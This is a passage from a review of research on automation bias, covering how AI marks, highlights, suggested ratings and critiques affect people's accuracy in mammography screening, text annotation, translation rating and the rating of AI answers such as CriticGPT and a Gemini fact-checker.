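| CADET II, 2008 | Two readers, and one with CAD | 87.7%, 87.2% | 97.4%, 96.9% | 7.06, 7.02 |

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because CADET II was designed to answer a different question from the American studies. But other studies did measure whether CAD helps a single reader, and their estimates ranged from a 20% increase in cancers found to almost none. In a 2011 talk described in AuntMinnie's *CARS flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011), Nishikawa tried to explain this range by dividing the studies into two groups. Studies in the first group compare a clinic before and after it adopts CAD. In the second group, a radiologist reads each mammogram without marks, records a decision, then looks at the marks and decides again. The before-and-after studies found an average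 increase of less than 2% in cancers detected. For the second group, AuntMinnie gives two averages, 5.3% and 9.3%.

Nishikawa argued that the number of cancers found is the wrong measure for a before-and-after study. Suppose 100 new cancers appear each year, and radiologists miss 20 of them but always catch those 20 the following year. Every year they find 80 new cancers and 20 left over from the year before, or 100 in all. Then CAD halves the misses. In the first year with CAD, they find 90 new cancers and the 20 left over, for a total of 110. In the second year, they find 90 new cancers and only 10 left over, so the total returns to 100. The total is then the same as before CAD, even though radiologists now find 10 of each year's cancers one year earlier.

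Nishikawa recommended looking at the size and stage of the cancers instead, since earlier detection should mean smaller tumours and lower stages. Fenton and colleagues did this in their 2011 paper. According to Yee, stage 1 cancers made up 60% of invasive cancers before CAD and 58% after, and the average tumour measured 18.6 mm before and 19.4 mm after. Nishikawa's arithmetic is right, but the study found no improvement on the measures he recommended.

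The studies in which radiologists read each case twice have a different problem, which Nishikawa acknowledged. If radiologists only skim the mammogram before the marks appear, any cancer they miss at first and catch on the second look counts as a success for CAD, although they would have found it by reading carefully the first time. The design also makes harm from CAD very hard to detect, because if radiologists follow the rule against dropping a finding because it has no mark, their second decision can only add recalls.

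Fenton suggested another reason, that radiologists in daily practice may use CAD less strictly than those following a study protocol. Having too few cancers to count was also a problem for all these studies. CAD can add only the cancers that radiologists miss, which Nishikawa put at probably fewer than 1 per 1,000 women screened. Fenton and colleagues calculated in 2007 that reliably measuring CAD's effect on sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms.

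Together, the American studies make it unlikely that the older marks had a large benefit. They do not establish that the marks made radiologists miss more cancers overall, though the results for the 107 radiologists in Lehman's study are a reason to suspect it.

### Wrong ratings from an apparent AI

Newer AI products often give a score or rating as well as a mark. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested what happens when the rating is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

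In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists are reported to have chosen the right category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced misjudged more than half of the mammograms that the AI had rated wrongly. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

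These drops aren't directly comparable with the much smaller effects of marks, because a category is a suggested label and not just a mark. The percentages also compare readings with right and wrong suggestions, rather than aided and unaided readings, so they don't measure over-reliance. The error rate was high too, with 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, and those 40 came straight after ten correct ones.

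A smaller study in Milan also used deliberately wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists each reviewed 200 examinations under three conditions. They followed the wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

### Where radiologists look when AI marks the image

Eye-tracking shows more directly how the marks affect radiologists. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them cancer cases, with and without a commercial AI. The AI scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100. It marks calcifications with diamonds and soft-tissue lesions with circles, according to Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes*.

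With the AI, the radiologists' area under the curve, which is the chance of rating a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity went from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, although neither change was statistically significant. Reading time stayed at about 30 seconds, but the radiologists looked at the area of the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%.

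Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search. It resembles the narrower search that marks caused in laboratory studies. The averages for all cancers don't show what happened to the cancers that the AI left unmarked, and whether the change is good or bad depends on those.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS screening programme as they read 60 cases, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial product made by Lunit. The AI had missed 14 of the cancers. Readers' median sensitivity for these fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On 14 normal cases that the AI had falsely marked, their median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it.

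Where and how often they looked changed much less. On the cancers the AI missed, readers fixated 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 without it. A 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain why they caught barely half as many cancers. They probably saw many of these cancers but decided not to recall the patient because the AI hadn't flagged anything, as the mammography experiments had suggested for CAD.

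The size of the loss calls for caution because the study had only ten readers, all of them read without AI first, and the AI had missed nearly a quarter of all the cases in the set, far more misses than a reader would meet in practice. The study does show that replacing old CAD with a current product doesn't eliminate the problem.

Marks don't always narrow a search. In the chest X-ray study *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists who were shown computer-generated marks reached the lesion sooner but spent longer on the whole image.

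### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence on current AI in a working programme comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its full results in *The Lancet*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and also helped them detect cancers.

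Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group without AI, a statistically significant difference, while specificity was 98.5% in both, according to epocrates. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screenings, after a clear result. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that their rate was 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. This difference was not statistically significant, but the trial had set out only to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse.

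The AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% in the trial's interim results, according to ecancer's January 2026 report.

Fewer interval cancers appear to explain only part of the rise in sensitivity. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group, which then had 82 interval cancers, compared with 262 and 93 in the other group. Screening with AI therefore found 76 more cancers but prevented only about 11 interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups roughly equal numbers of cancers to begin with, so most of the extra ones would probably have been found at a later screening or never have caused harm. If screening with AI had found only 11 more cancers, with the same drop in interval cancers, sensitivity would have been about 77%.

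Finding a cancer one screening earlier can still help the patient a lot. Epocrates also reports that the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of more aggressive types, which suggests that some of the earlier detection was useful.

### What differed between CAD and the Swedish AI

One difference is the AI's accuracy, which has a large effect in the net-effect formula. Suppose readers catch 32 percentage points fewer of the cancers that the AI misses, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. If the AI marks 60% of cancers correctly, this lowers overall sensitivity by 12.8 points, and readers would have to gain 21 points on the marked cancers to make up for it. If it marks 90%, the drop is 3.2 points and a gain of 3.6 is enough. The loss in practice is probably well below 32 points, which would reduce both required gains in proportion.

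The number of false marks has probably changed even more. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, on the most optimistic assumptions, the older CAD would place 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each cancer it helped a radiologist find. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, it marked 73 of 89 normal cases, and all 19 radiologists recalled more women when they used it. This did not happen in the British trial, perhaps because its organisers had shown readers what typical false marks looked like.

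Imaging Technology News (2025) describes an American study in which a current AI caught 74.4% of cancers and wrongly flagged about 14% of women without cancer, counting only "elevated risk" scores as positive. CAD in the British trial correctly marked about the same share of cancers, 75%, but it also marked most of the normal cases. The comparison is rough because the two sets of cases were very different, and the British one contained many cancers that screening had already missed. Still, it suggests that much of the progress has been in reducing false marks on normal tissue.

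A product can lose this advantage if its users set the threshold too low. When the American researchers also counted intermediate scores as positive, the AI caught 94.0% of cancers but flagged 41.8% of all examinations. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers also took longer over cases with more prompts, with a median of 25 seconds for cases with none and 34 seconds for those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

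While CAD in the American clinics only added marks, the AI's score in Sweden also determined how many radiologists read each case, which moved their effort towards the examinations most likely to show cancer. A second radiologist can catch what the first one misses in those examinations, though less reliably if both have seen the same misleading marks.

### Why the trial cannot isolate the effect of the marks

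The Swedish trial compared two complete ways of screening. In the AI group, radiologists had the AI's help in finding cancers, and many examinations had one reader instead of two. The trial measured the combined effect of these changes, which is what a health service needs to know when deciding whether to adopt the system. It can't show whether the marks themselves helped, because the sorting could have produced the whole benefit while the marks had no effect or even did some harm.

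The interval cancers limit how much harm there could have been. If radiologists had become much less careful with examinations that the AI rated as safe, more women would probably have been diagnosed with cancer after a clear result, but the trial found slightly fewer. This is again an average, though, and it could hide radiologists detecting fewer of the cancers that the AI missed.

Sorting cases by AI risk score can also change how radiologists search, even without marks on the images. Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that people miss more targets when targets are rare. About 0.4% of women screened in North America have cancer, and if AI removed the safest half of the cases, the rate among the rest would rise to only about 0.8%. Radiologists might behave as though the rate were much higher and search harder than it justifies. They might search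 less thoroughly when the AI has scored a case as low risk.

To separate these effects, a trial would need at least one more group, in which the AI sorts the examinations in the same way but the radiologists don't see its marks. Comparing that group with the full AI group would show what the marks add. The researchers would also have to report results separately for cancers the AI had marked and cancers it had missed, using the hidden marks to classify those in the new group.

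## How highlights change the judgement of text

With computer-aided detection (CAD), mammogram readers caught slightly more of the cancers it marked and fewer of those it didn't. Most experiments on text can't show whether highlights have the same effect, because they report only average accuracy instead of counting marked and unmarked flaws separately.

### Sorting abstracts with good and bad highlights

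Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) deliberately varied the quality of highlights in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*. They paid online workers to answer a yes-or-no question about a short text: whether a research abstract described a study of older adults, whether it described technology for online social interaction, or whether an Amazon review was about a book. Most of the highlights came from other workers, who had marked the passages that supported their own answers. Two of the researchers then rated each passage as useful if it could help somebody reach the right answer, neutral if it was no help, and bad if it could lead them to the wrong one.

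In the main experiment, 1,337 workers in six randomly assigned groups made 14,085 judgements. One group saw no highlights, and four saw highlights that were useful on 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the texts. The last group saw a blend of all the highlights on each text, with darker shading where more workers had agreed. The instructions said only that the highlights might help.

Useful highlights did not make workers significantly more accurate. Without highlights, median accuracy was 67% on both questions about abstracts (older adults and technology) and 94% on the reviews. When every highlight was useful, accuracy rose to 78% on the older adults question, which could easily be due to chance, and stayed the same on the other two tasks.

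Poor highlights sometimes hurt workers' performance. On the technology question, workers who saw only useless highlights were significantly less accurate than those who saw only useful ones, but not significantly less than those who saw none. On the reviews, the group with 33% useful highlights did significantly worse than every other group, including the one without highlights.

Ramírez and colleagues also broke the results down by the quality of the highlight on each text, using a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true "yes" cases that people find:

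F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and low precision or low recall lowers it. If a worker says "yes" to 40 abstracts, 30 of them correctly, and 50 abstracts were relevant in total, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67.

On the technology question, F1 without highlights was 0.72. The table shows the scores with highlights.

| Highlight on the abstract | 0% useful | 33% useful | 66% useful | 100% useful |
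|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.55 | – |
| Neutral | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | – |
| Useful, but not the best passage | – | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Good | – | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The very poor result in the top row isn't directly comparable with the 0.72, which covers all the abstracts. The top row covers only abstracts that had a bad highlight, and these may have been harder to judge.

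The abstracts behind the scores in the top row may also have included fewer relevant papers. A highlighted passage can wrongly suggest "yes" only when the answer is "no", and F1 falls when true "yes" cases are rare, even if people are just as accurate. Suppose workers recognise 80% of relevant abstracts and reject 80% of irrelevant ones. If 40 abstracts in 100 are relevant, F1 is 0.76. If only 10 are relevant, it is 0.44. A fair test would compare the scores in the top row with those of unaided workers on the same abstracts. The comparison between randomly assigned groups doesn't have this problem, and it showed less harm.

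The top row also doesn't fit the idea that bad highlights do the most harm when people have learned to trust the highlighter. If that were the main influence, the 66% group should have the lowest score, but it has the highest.

### Workers who saw only useless highlights

Workers who saw only unhelpful highlights answered faster than those whose highlights were 33% useful. On the technology question, they took a median of 18.5 seconds per abstract, the shortest time of any group, compared with 32.5 seconds for workers without highlights.

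Ramírez and colleagues think that these workers learned the highlights were useless and turned to the rest of the text. This would be easier to learn when the highlights are useless in every text. A worker whose highlights help one time in three has a reason to keep checking them, which takes time and sometimes leads to mistakes. Workers with highlights made fewer mistakes as they went on, while those without highlights did not, which supports this explanation. It also fits the letter-search experiment, in which unreliable circles did little harm.

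This explanation doesn't fully account for the decision times, though. Workers who ignored the highlights should have taken about as long as workers who had none, but the workers shown these highlights took little more than half as long. Some may have skipped the highlighted passage and skimmed the rest. The task also included test questions with a minimum accuracy, which may have removed the workers whom the highlights misled most. Decision times alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

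In another experiment, with 1,035 workers, three algorithms of the time produced the highlights. Only 18% to 62% of the highlights were useful, depending on the algorithm and the question. On all three questions, F1 was lower with highlights from any single algorithm than without highlights. One of the algorithms, Bert-QA, looked for a supporting passage even when the abstract contained none.

Those algorithms are now outdated. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes a family of translation evaluators called ORBIT, the best of which finds errors as well as human experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost. But according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the best automatic systems in the 2025 WMT contest had an F1 of only 9–13% when scored character by character, compared with 47% for human annotators. The 2019 results about people still matter, because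 the researchers controlled the quality of the highlights in the main experiment.

### Highlights that made wrong answers look right

Some highlights in AI answers mean nearly the opposite of a mark on a mammogram, which means that something may be wrong. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to tag the key facts in a question and then tag the same facts wherever the answer used them. On screen, matching colours show which parts of the answer draw on which parts of the question.

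In the study, 63 students judged whether AI answers to maths and reading questions were right. Each student checked ten answers from a pool in which half were wrong, and had at most two minutes per answer. Students were randomly assigned to see the answers with or without coloured highlights.

| Answers judged correctly | Without highlights | With highlights | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
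| The AI was right | 78.8% | 84.5% | +5.7 |
| The AI was wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% | −17.4 |

The highlights made students more likely to accept answers, right or wrong. Students accepted 45% of the wrong answers with highlights and 28% without, which is over-reliance as defined earlier. Results varied a lot among students, and each group had only about 31 people. A rough calculation from the published spreads gives a range of 4 to 31 percentage points for the increase in wrong answers accepted. The increase in right answers accepted could be due to chance.

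Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still raise overall accuracy in practice, because models are right more often than they are wrong. The break-even formula from the mammography section gives 17.4 / (5.7 + 17.4), so on their figures highlights raise accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Above about 78%, however, a student who accepted every answer unread would be more accurate than either group. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether highlights help, because the point of having a person check a good model is to catch its few wrong answers, and the students with highlights caught fewer of those.

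This experiment shows that a highlight by itself can persuade people, but it doesn't show that they neglect text without highlights. The students may have read everything and taken the colours as a sign of careful work.

### Law students who were faster and no less accurate

The best result in favour of highlights comes from Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*. They recruited 206 students from nine American law schools to read three legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answer multiple-choice questions about them. The highlights came from a commercial model that summarises a complaint in one sentence, with darker shading on the words that most influenced the summary. The researchers randomly assigned each student to see the highlights, the summary, both or neither.

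Students with only the highlights finished 30% sooner than students with no help. Students with only the summary were no faster than those with no help, and students with both were slower than those with only the highlights. Average accuracy was between 85.4% and 87.7% in all four groups. The highlights also made no measurable difference to how strong the students thought each case was, how much they wrote to explain their view, or whether they scrolled to the end of the complaint.

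These measures probably could not have revealed neglect of unmarked text. Two lawyers had approved the model's summary for 58 of 100 complaints, and the researchers chose only from those 58. They did not deliberately introduce any misses, and they left the effect of AI mistakes for later work.

The task also protected the students, because the questions stayed on screen beside the complaint and each had a definite answer in the text. A student who hadn't found the answer knew to keep looking, and there was no time limit. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that students took as long as they needed, so that any advantage from the highlights appeared as saved time. They expect differences in accuracy to appear under time pressure. But a reviewer who has found the wrong date in the penicillin answer can't tell from the page whether there is another flaw.

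The statistics also do not rule out a small loss. The equivalence test allowed for differences between the groups of up to half a standard deviation, or about 7 percentage points, and the losses in the British mammography trial were smaller than that.

Still, the researchers did look for some signs that highlights had drawn attention away from the other text. If they had, students with highlights should have done better on questions whose answers were highlighted and worse on the rest. They did no better on the highlighted ones, and the pattern of answers to each question was much the same in every group. But with only about 50 students per group, scores on a single question would have had to differ by roughly 13 points between two groups for the difference to stand out.

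In a parallel 2023 paper, the same team reported that students divided their time among the sections of a complaint in the same way with or without highlights. The software recorded which text was on screen each second, so it could not detect shifts of attention within a single screen of text. The experiment is good evidence that highlights can be harmless when people look up facts, but much weaker evidence about their effect when people search for an unknown number of errors.

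### Unmarked errors in translations

In their test of AI-assisted translation rating, Zouhar and colleagues used 12 of every 100 segments as attention checks. They replaced part of the translation in these segments with nonsense and left it unmarked. Raters also scored the intact version at another point, so the researchers could compare the two scores.

Raters who worked with the AI's marks put a mark on the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for raters without them. But they scored the damaged version lower than the intact one only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for raters without the marks.

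The average scores suggest that the AI's highlights narrowed the gap between intact and damaged translations by lowering the scores of the intact ones. Damaged translations averaged 52.6 with or without highlights, while intact ones averaged 79.5 without them and 75.8 with them. Highlights can therefore help people find an error and still make their ratings less sensitive to it.

The nonsense was blatant, such as squirrels turning up in a sentence about a postponed meeting. The raters' success shows that they kept reading the unmarked text, but they might still have missed a subtle mistranslation there. They reacted to the AI's failures, accepting 84% of its marks in the document just before an attention check and 73% in the document just after.

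The evidence on real errors is harder to interpret. On the 24% of segments where the AI marked nothing, raters added nothing 88% of the time. Zouhar and colleagues took this as confirmation that the AI had missed very little, but it could also mean that the lack of highlights reassured the raters. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), two automatic detectors, one of them a later version of the same system, covered only 36–49% of the errors that human annotators had marked, which is a reason to doubt that the AI was so thorough. However, unaided raters had found so few errors that most segments would have had no additions anyway. Settling the matter would require knowing how many errors unaided raters marked in those same segments.

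The marks also lowered the average score over all translations from 81.8 to 76.7 and made raters agree more. The correlation between two raters' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53, which Zouhar and colleagues read as a sign of better quality. But raters who see the same marks will tend to agree more whether or not the marks are right, so the increase could reflect shared influence rather than better judgement. The raters and the automatic system, which was built on GPT-4, both ranked a GPT-4 translator first. The researchers warn that their method favours translators built on the same model as the highlighter.

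### Where translators made their edits

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied professionals who correct machine translations rather than rate them. Of the 42 translators the project employed, 24 did the main task, half into Italian and half into Dutch. Some saw no highlights. Others saw highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty, a detector trained to find errors, or edits that at least two of three earlier translators had agreed on.

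The researchers laid each set of highlights over text edited by translators who had seen none, to test whether highlights attract edits or merely fall where people would edit anyway. The table shows the share of characters that translators edited inside and outside the highlighted areas, calculated from the published ratios. The first figure in each pair is for translators who saw no highlights, and the second is for those who did.

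| Highlights | Dutch, inside | Dutch, outside | Italian, inside | Italian, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier translators | 28%, 26% | 11%, 6% | 18%, 37% | 3%, 8% |
| Trained detector | 28%, 24% | 12%, 7% | 14%, 28% | 4%, 14% |
| Model uncertainty | 22%, 20% | 12%, 8% | 11%, 25% | 4%, 11% |

In Dutch, translators who saw highlights edited the highlighted text about as much as those who didn't, but edited the rest a third to nearly a half less. Of all these text experiments, this result is the most similar to the drop in detection of unmarked cancers. In Italian, translators with highlights edited more everywhere, perhaps because the highlights made them more cautious.

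Only three translators worked with each combination of language and highlights, and translators differ greatly in how much they edit, so a few individuals could account for either pattern. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may contribute. Fewer edits also don't necessarily mean more errors, because some edits are matters of taste.

The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, for example by reversing a statement's meaning or changing a number. Translators with highlights fixed 16–20% more of these errors than translators without them. Most of the planted errors had been highlighted, so this is mainly evidence that highlights help translators fix highlighted errors.

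Most translators nonetheless said afterwards that the highlights had not influenced their edits or helped them find errors. Some said they had stopped relying on the highlights after noticing errors the highlights had missed, and had checked every sentence instead, as the workers with useless highlights may also have done. The logs are better evidence than the questionnaires where the two disagree.

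### Suggested labels

People follow a suggested answer more readily than one might expect from the small effects of highlights. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations. Annotators read excerpts from community conversations, mainly about vaccines and health in New York, and chose which themes applied. Some saw no suggestions, some saw a list of themes proposed by a language model, with or without a note that it came from AI, and some saw those themes already highlighted among the options.

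Five annotators chose themes for each excerpt. When they worked without suggestions, an average of 40% of the themes that GPT-4 would have proposed were chosen by at least three of them. With suggestions, the figure was 81–87%. All five chose a proposed theme 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time when the themes were already highlighted.

Seeing GPT-4's suggestions changed the apparent findings. The unaided majority applied one theme, people basing vaccine decisions on data, to 4 excerpts, while annotators who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19. The suggestions also inflated GPT-4's measured performance. Its F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

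The annotators failed simple comprehension checks no more often with suggestions than without, and felt more confident, so they were not simply clicking through. Since the themes are a matter of interpretation, some of the changes may have been improvements. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) gives an example of AI advice correcting people in a task like the one Ramírez and colleagues used. Two language models picked out a paper that belonged in the review after two human screeners had rejected it. Schroeder and colleagues could not say how much of the shift was improvement, but the labels were plainly no longer independent evidence about the model.

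Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people a task with right answers. Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written these figures themselves and made some of them wrong. People caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke one of the rules for what should count, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

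The experiment had no group without suggestions, so the 31% may mostly reflect how hard those rules were to apply. Beck and colleagues did randomise other features of the task. People who had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, which is at odds with the idea that people quickly learn how far to trust a tool. People who liked AI and automation accepted more of the wrong suggestions than sceptics did.

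Highlighters may miss the same errors that people find hard to spot. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a prompted detector found at least part of 74.9% of the passages that human annotators had labelled as unsupported by a source text. Most of the apparent misses were labelling mistakes, and excluding them raises the figure to about 89%. The most common real misses were overgeneralisations, where a statement goes further than its source. The claim that penicillin accounts for the whole fall in deaths is one such error.

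Highlights based on a model's uncertainty have a related weakness. *SpanUQ* (2026) notes that a model's answers vary least when it confidently repeats the same false claim, so the method leaves that claim unmarked and readers may reasonably assume someone has checked it. The paper does not test this design argument on readers.

### How much time highlights save

The evidence that highlights save time is stronger than the evidence that they improve accuracy, though the amount of time saved varies widely. The table gives times per item, except for Nielsen and colleagues, whose figures cover all three complaints.

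| Experiment | Without aid | With aid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramírez and colleagues, six abstracts per page | 23.4 s | 13.1 s | −44% |
| Ramírez and colleagues, twelve pages of three | 31.5 s | 20.7 s | −34% |
| Nielsen and colleagues, highlights only | 22.3 min | 15.7 min | −30% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 62.4 s | 47.3 s | −24% |
| Zouhar and colleagues | 58 s | 52 s | −10% |
| Schroeder and colleagues, suggested labels | 54 s | 66–79 s | +22% to +45% |

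The figures for Ramírez and colleagues come from a follow-up with 255 workers, long abstracts and highlights that were useful 83% of the time. Median accuracy was 67% with and without highlights. The 44% saving needs some caution because many workers gave up when they saw six long abstracts on a page. Only 23% of those assigned to the version without highlights took on the task, compared with 41% of those assigned to the version with them. The workers who stayed without highlights were probably more patient and may have read more slowly. Still, getting more people to start a tedious job is a practical benefit.

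Nielsen and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Norkute and colleagues that is closer to reviewing AI output. Two legal editors checked AI-written summaries against the original complaints. Shading the words that had most influenced the summary cut their time from 148 seconds to 83. Highlighting the words that appeared in both texts saved no time. The study had only two participants and didn't measure quality, so it mainly shows that the choice of what to highlight can greatly affect review time.

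Highlights seem to save the most time when one passage can settle the question, and the least when people must check every highlight and still read the rest of the text. Sarti and colleagues found no consistent gain in speed. With highlights, many translators worked faster on social media posts but slower on medical abstracts, where they may have stopped to check highlighted terms. Annotators in Schroeder's experiment took longer partly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

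Time per marked error can overstate how much work highlights save. Zouhar and colleagues report that it fell from 71 seconds to 31, mostly because the AI more than tripled the number of errors marked. Raters spent only 10% less time on each segment. The researchers found that skipping the segments where the AI marked nothing would save more, cutting the budget by up to 24% and changing the order of only one pair of translation systems. But this relies entirely on the highlighter to find the segments with errors, since nobody would read the ones it left unmarked.

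## How AI assistance changes ratings of AI answers

Most people in the text experiments sorted documents, read lawsuits or corrected translations. Raters who help train chatbots instead judge whether an AI's answer is correct, or which of two answers is better. Several research groups have tested AI assistance for these judgments, but usually as critiques, evidence or suggested answers, and seldom as highlights alone.

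### Critiques attached to lines of code

OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early attempt to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to read a question and a coding answer, quote the lines that looked wrong and write a comment under each. They call the quoted lines highlights, and the main version of CriticGPT produced about four per answer.

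The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's Python code and describe them, so they would know the bugs in advance. The contractors also had to check that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Contractors from the same pool then reviewed the code, either alone or starting from a model's draft review. They had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each answer.

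CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code, caught far more of the deliberately inserted bugs than unaided contractors. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. People who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete reviews than people working alone. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself, but more than people working alone.

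When a critique reports an imaginary bug, it marks correct work as wrong and argues for the mark. McAleese and colleagues warn that this could mislead raters into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Critiques that caught more real bugs also tended to report more imaginary ones. The system generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest sum of a quality score and a bonus for each highlight. Raising the bonus produced longer critiques with more of both kinds of bug. The researchers did not know which setting would give the best labels, because finding out would have meant collecting a separate set of training data for each.

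People using CriticGPT wrote reviews that were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted the model's comments but seldom added new ones. They may have stopped looking for bugs the model missed, or they may have been unable to find them. The published averages don't show which explanation is right, because they combine the bugs CriticGPT caught with the ones it missed.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater saw the answer with the critique, which led to a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The gap suggests that CriticGPT found real errors, but it probably overstates how many, because the 24% covers only answers in which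 CriticGPT had reported a problem, and some raters may have believed critiques that were wrong.

Later studies have set a harder test by checking whether a person with AI assistance does better than both an unaided person and the AI alone, and what happens when the AI is wrong. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT did better than individual reviewers, but that people working with it did not do better than CriticGPT alone.

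### Google DeepMind's fact-checking assistant

Jain and colleagues started with 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

The researchers then trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict as the AI's rating, and used the share of usable runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while ordinary online raters working without help were right on 75.1%.

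However, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, and unaided raters did better. A developer could therefore let the AI rate the other sentences and send these 280 to people, so Jain and colleagues focused on how to help people rate them.

The study divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's output. The table shows the share of correct ratings for five of the groups.

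| What raters saw | AI was right | AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposed arguments | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

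The figure of 45% is worked out from the other two in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.

Selected evidence helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but caused clear over-reliance when it was wrong (p < 0.001). A verdict with only a confidence score also made raters significantly worse when the AI was wrong. A verdict alone had a similar but smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

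The break-even formula from the mammography section shows why the average hides this. With reasoning and verdicts, raters gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong, so the AI had to be right on roughly 53% of the sentences for them to benefit overall. It was right on 60.5%, so the net gain was small and not statistically significant. The AI was right much more often on sentences where it was confident, so a team that compared displays by average accuracy over all 1,918 sentences could easily prefer the one that misled raters most. When the AI was confident, though, it was more accurate alone than people were with any of the displays.

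The evidence that verdicts do harm is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The overall improvement with selected evidence had a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group. If none of the nine displays had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would still be nearly one in five.

### Why the verdicts misled people

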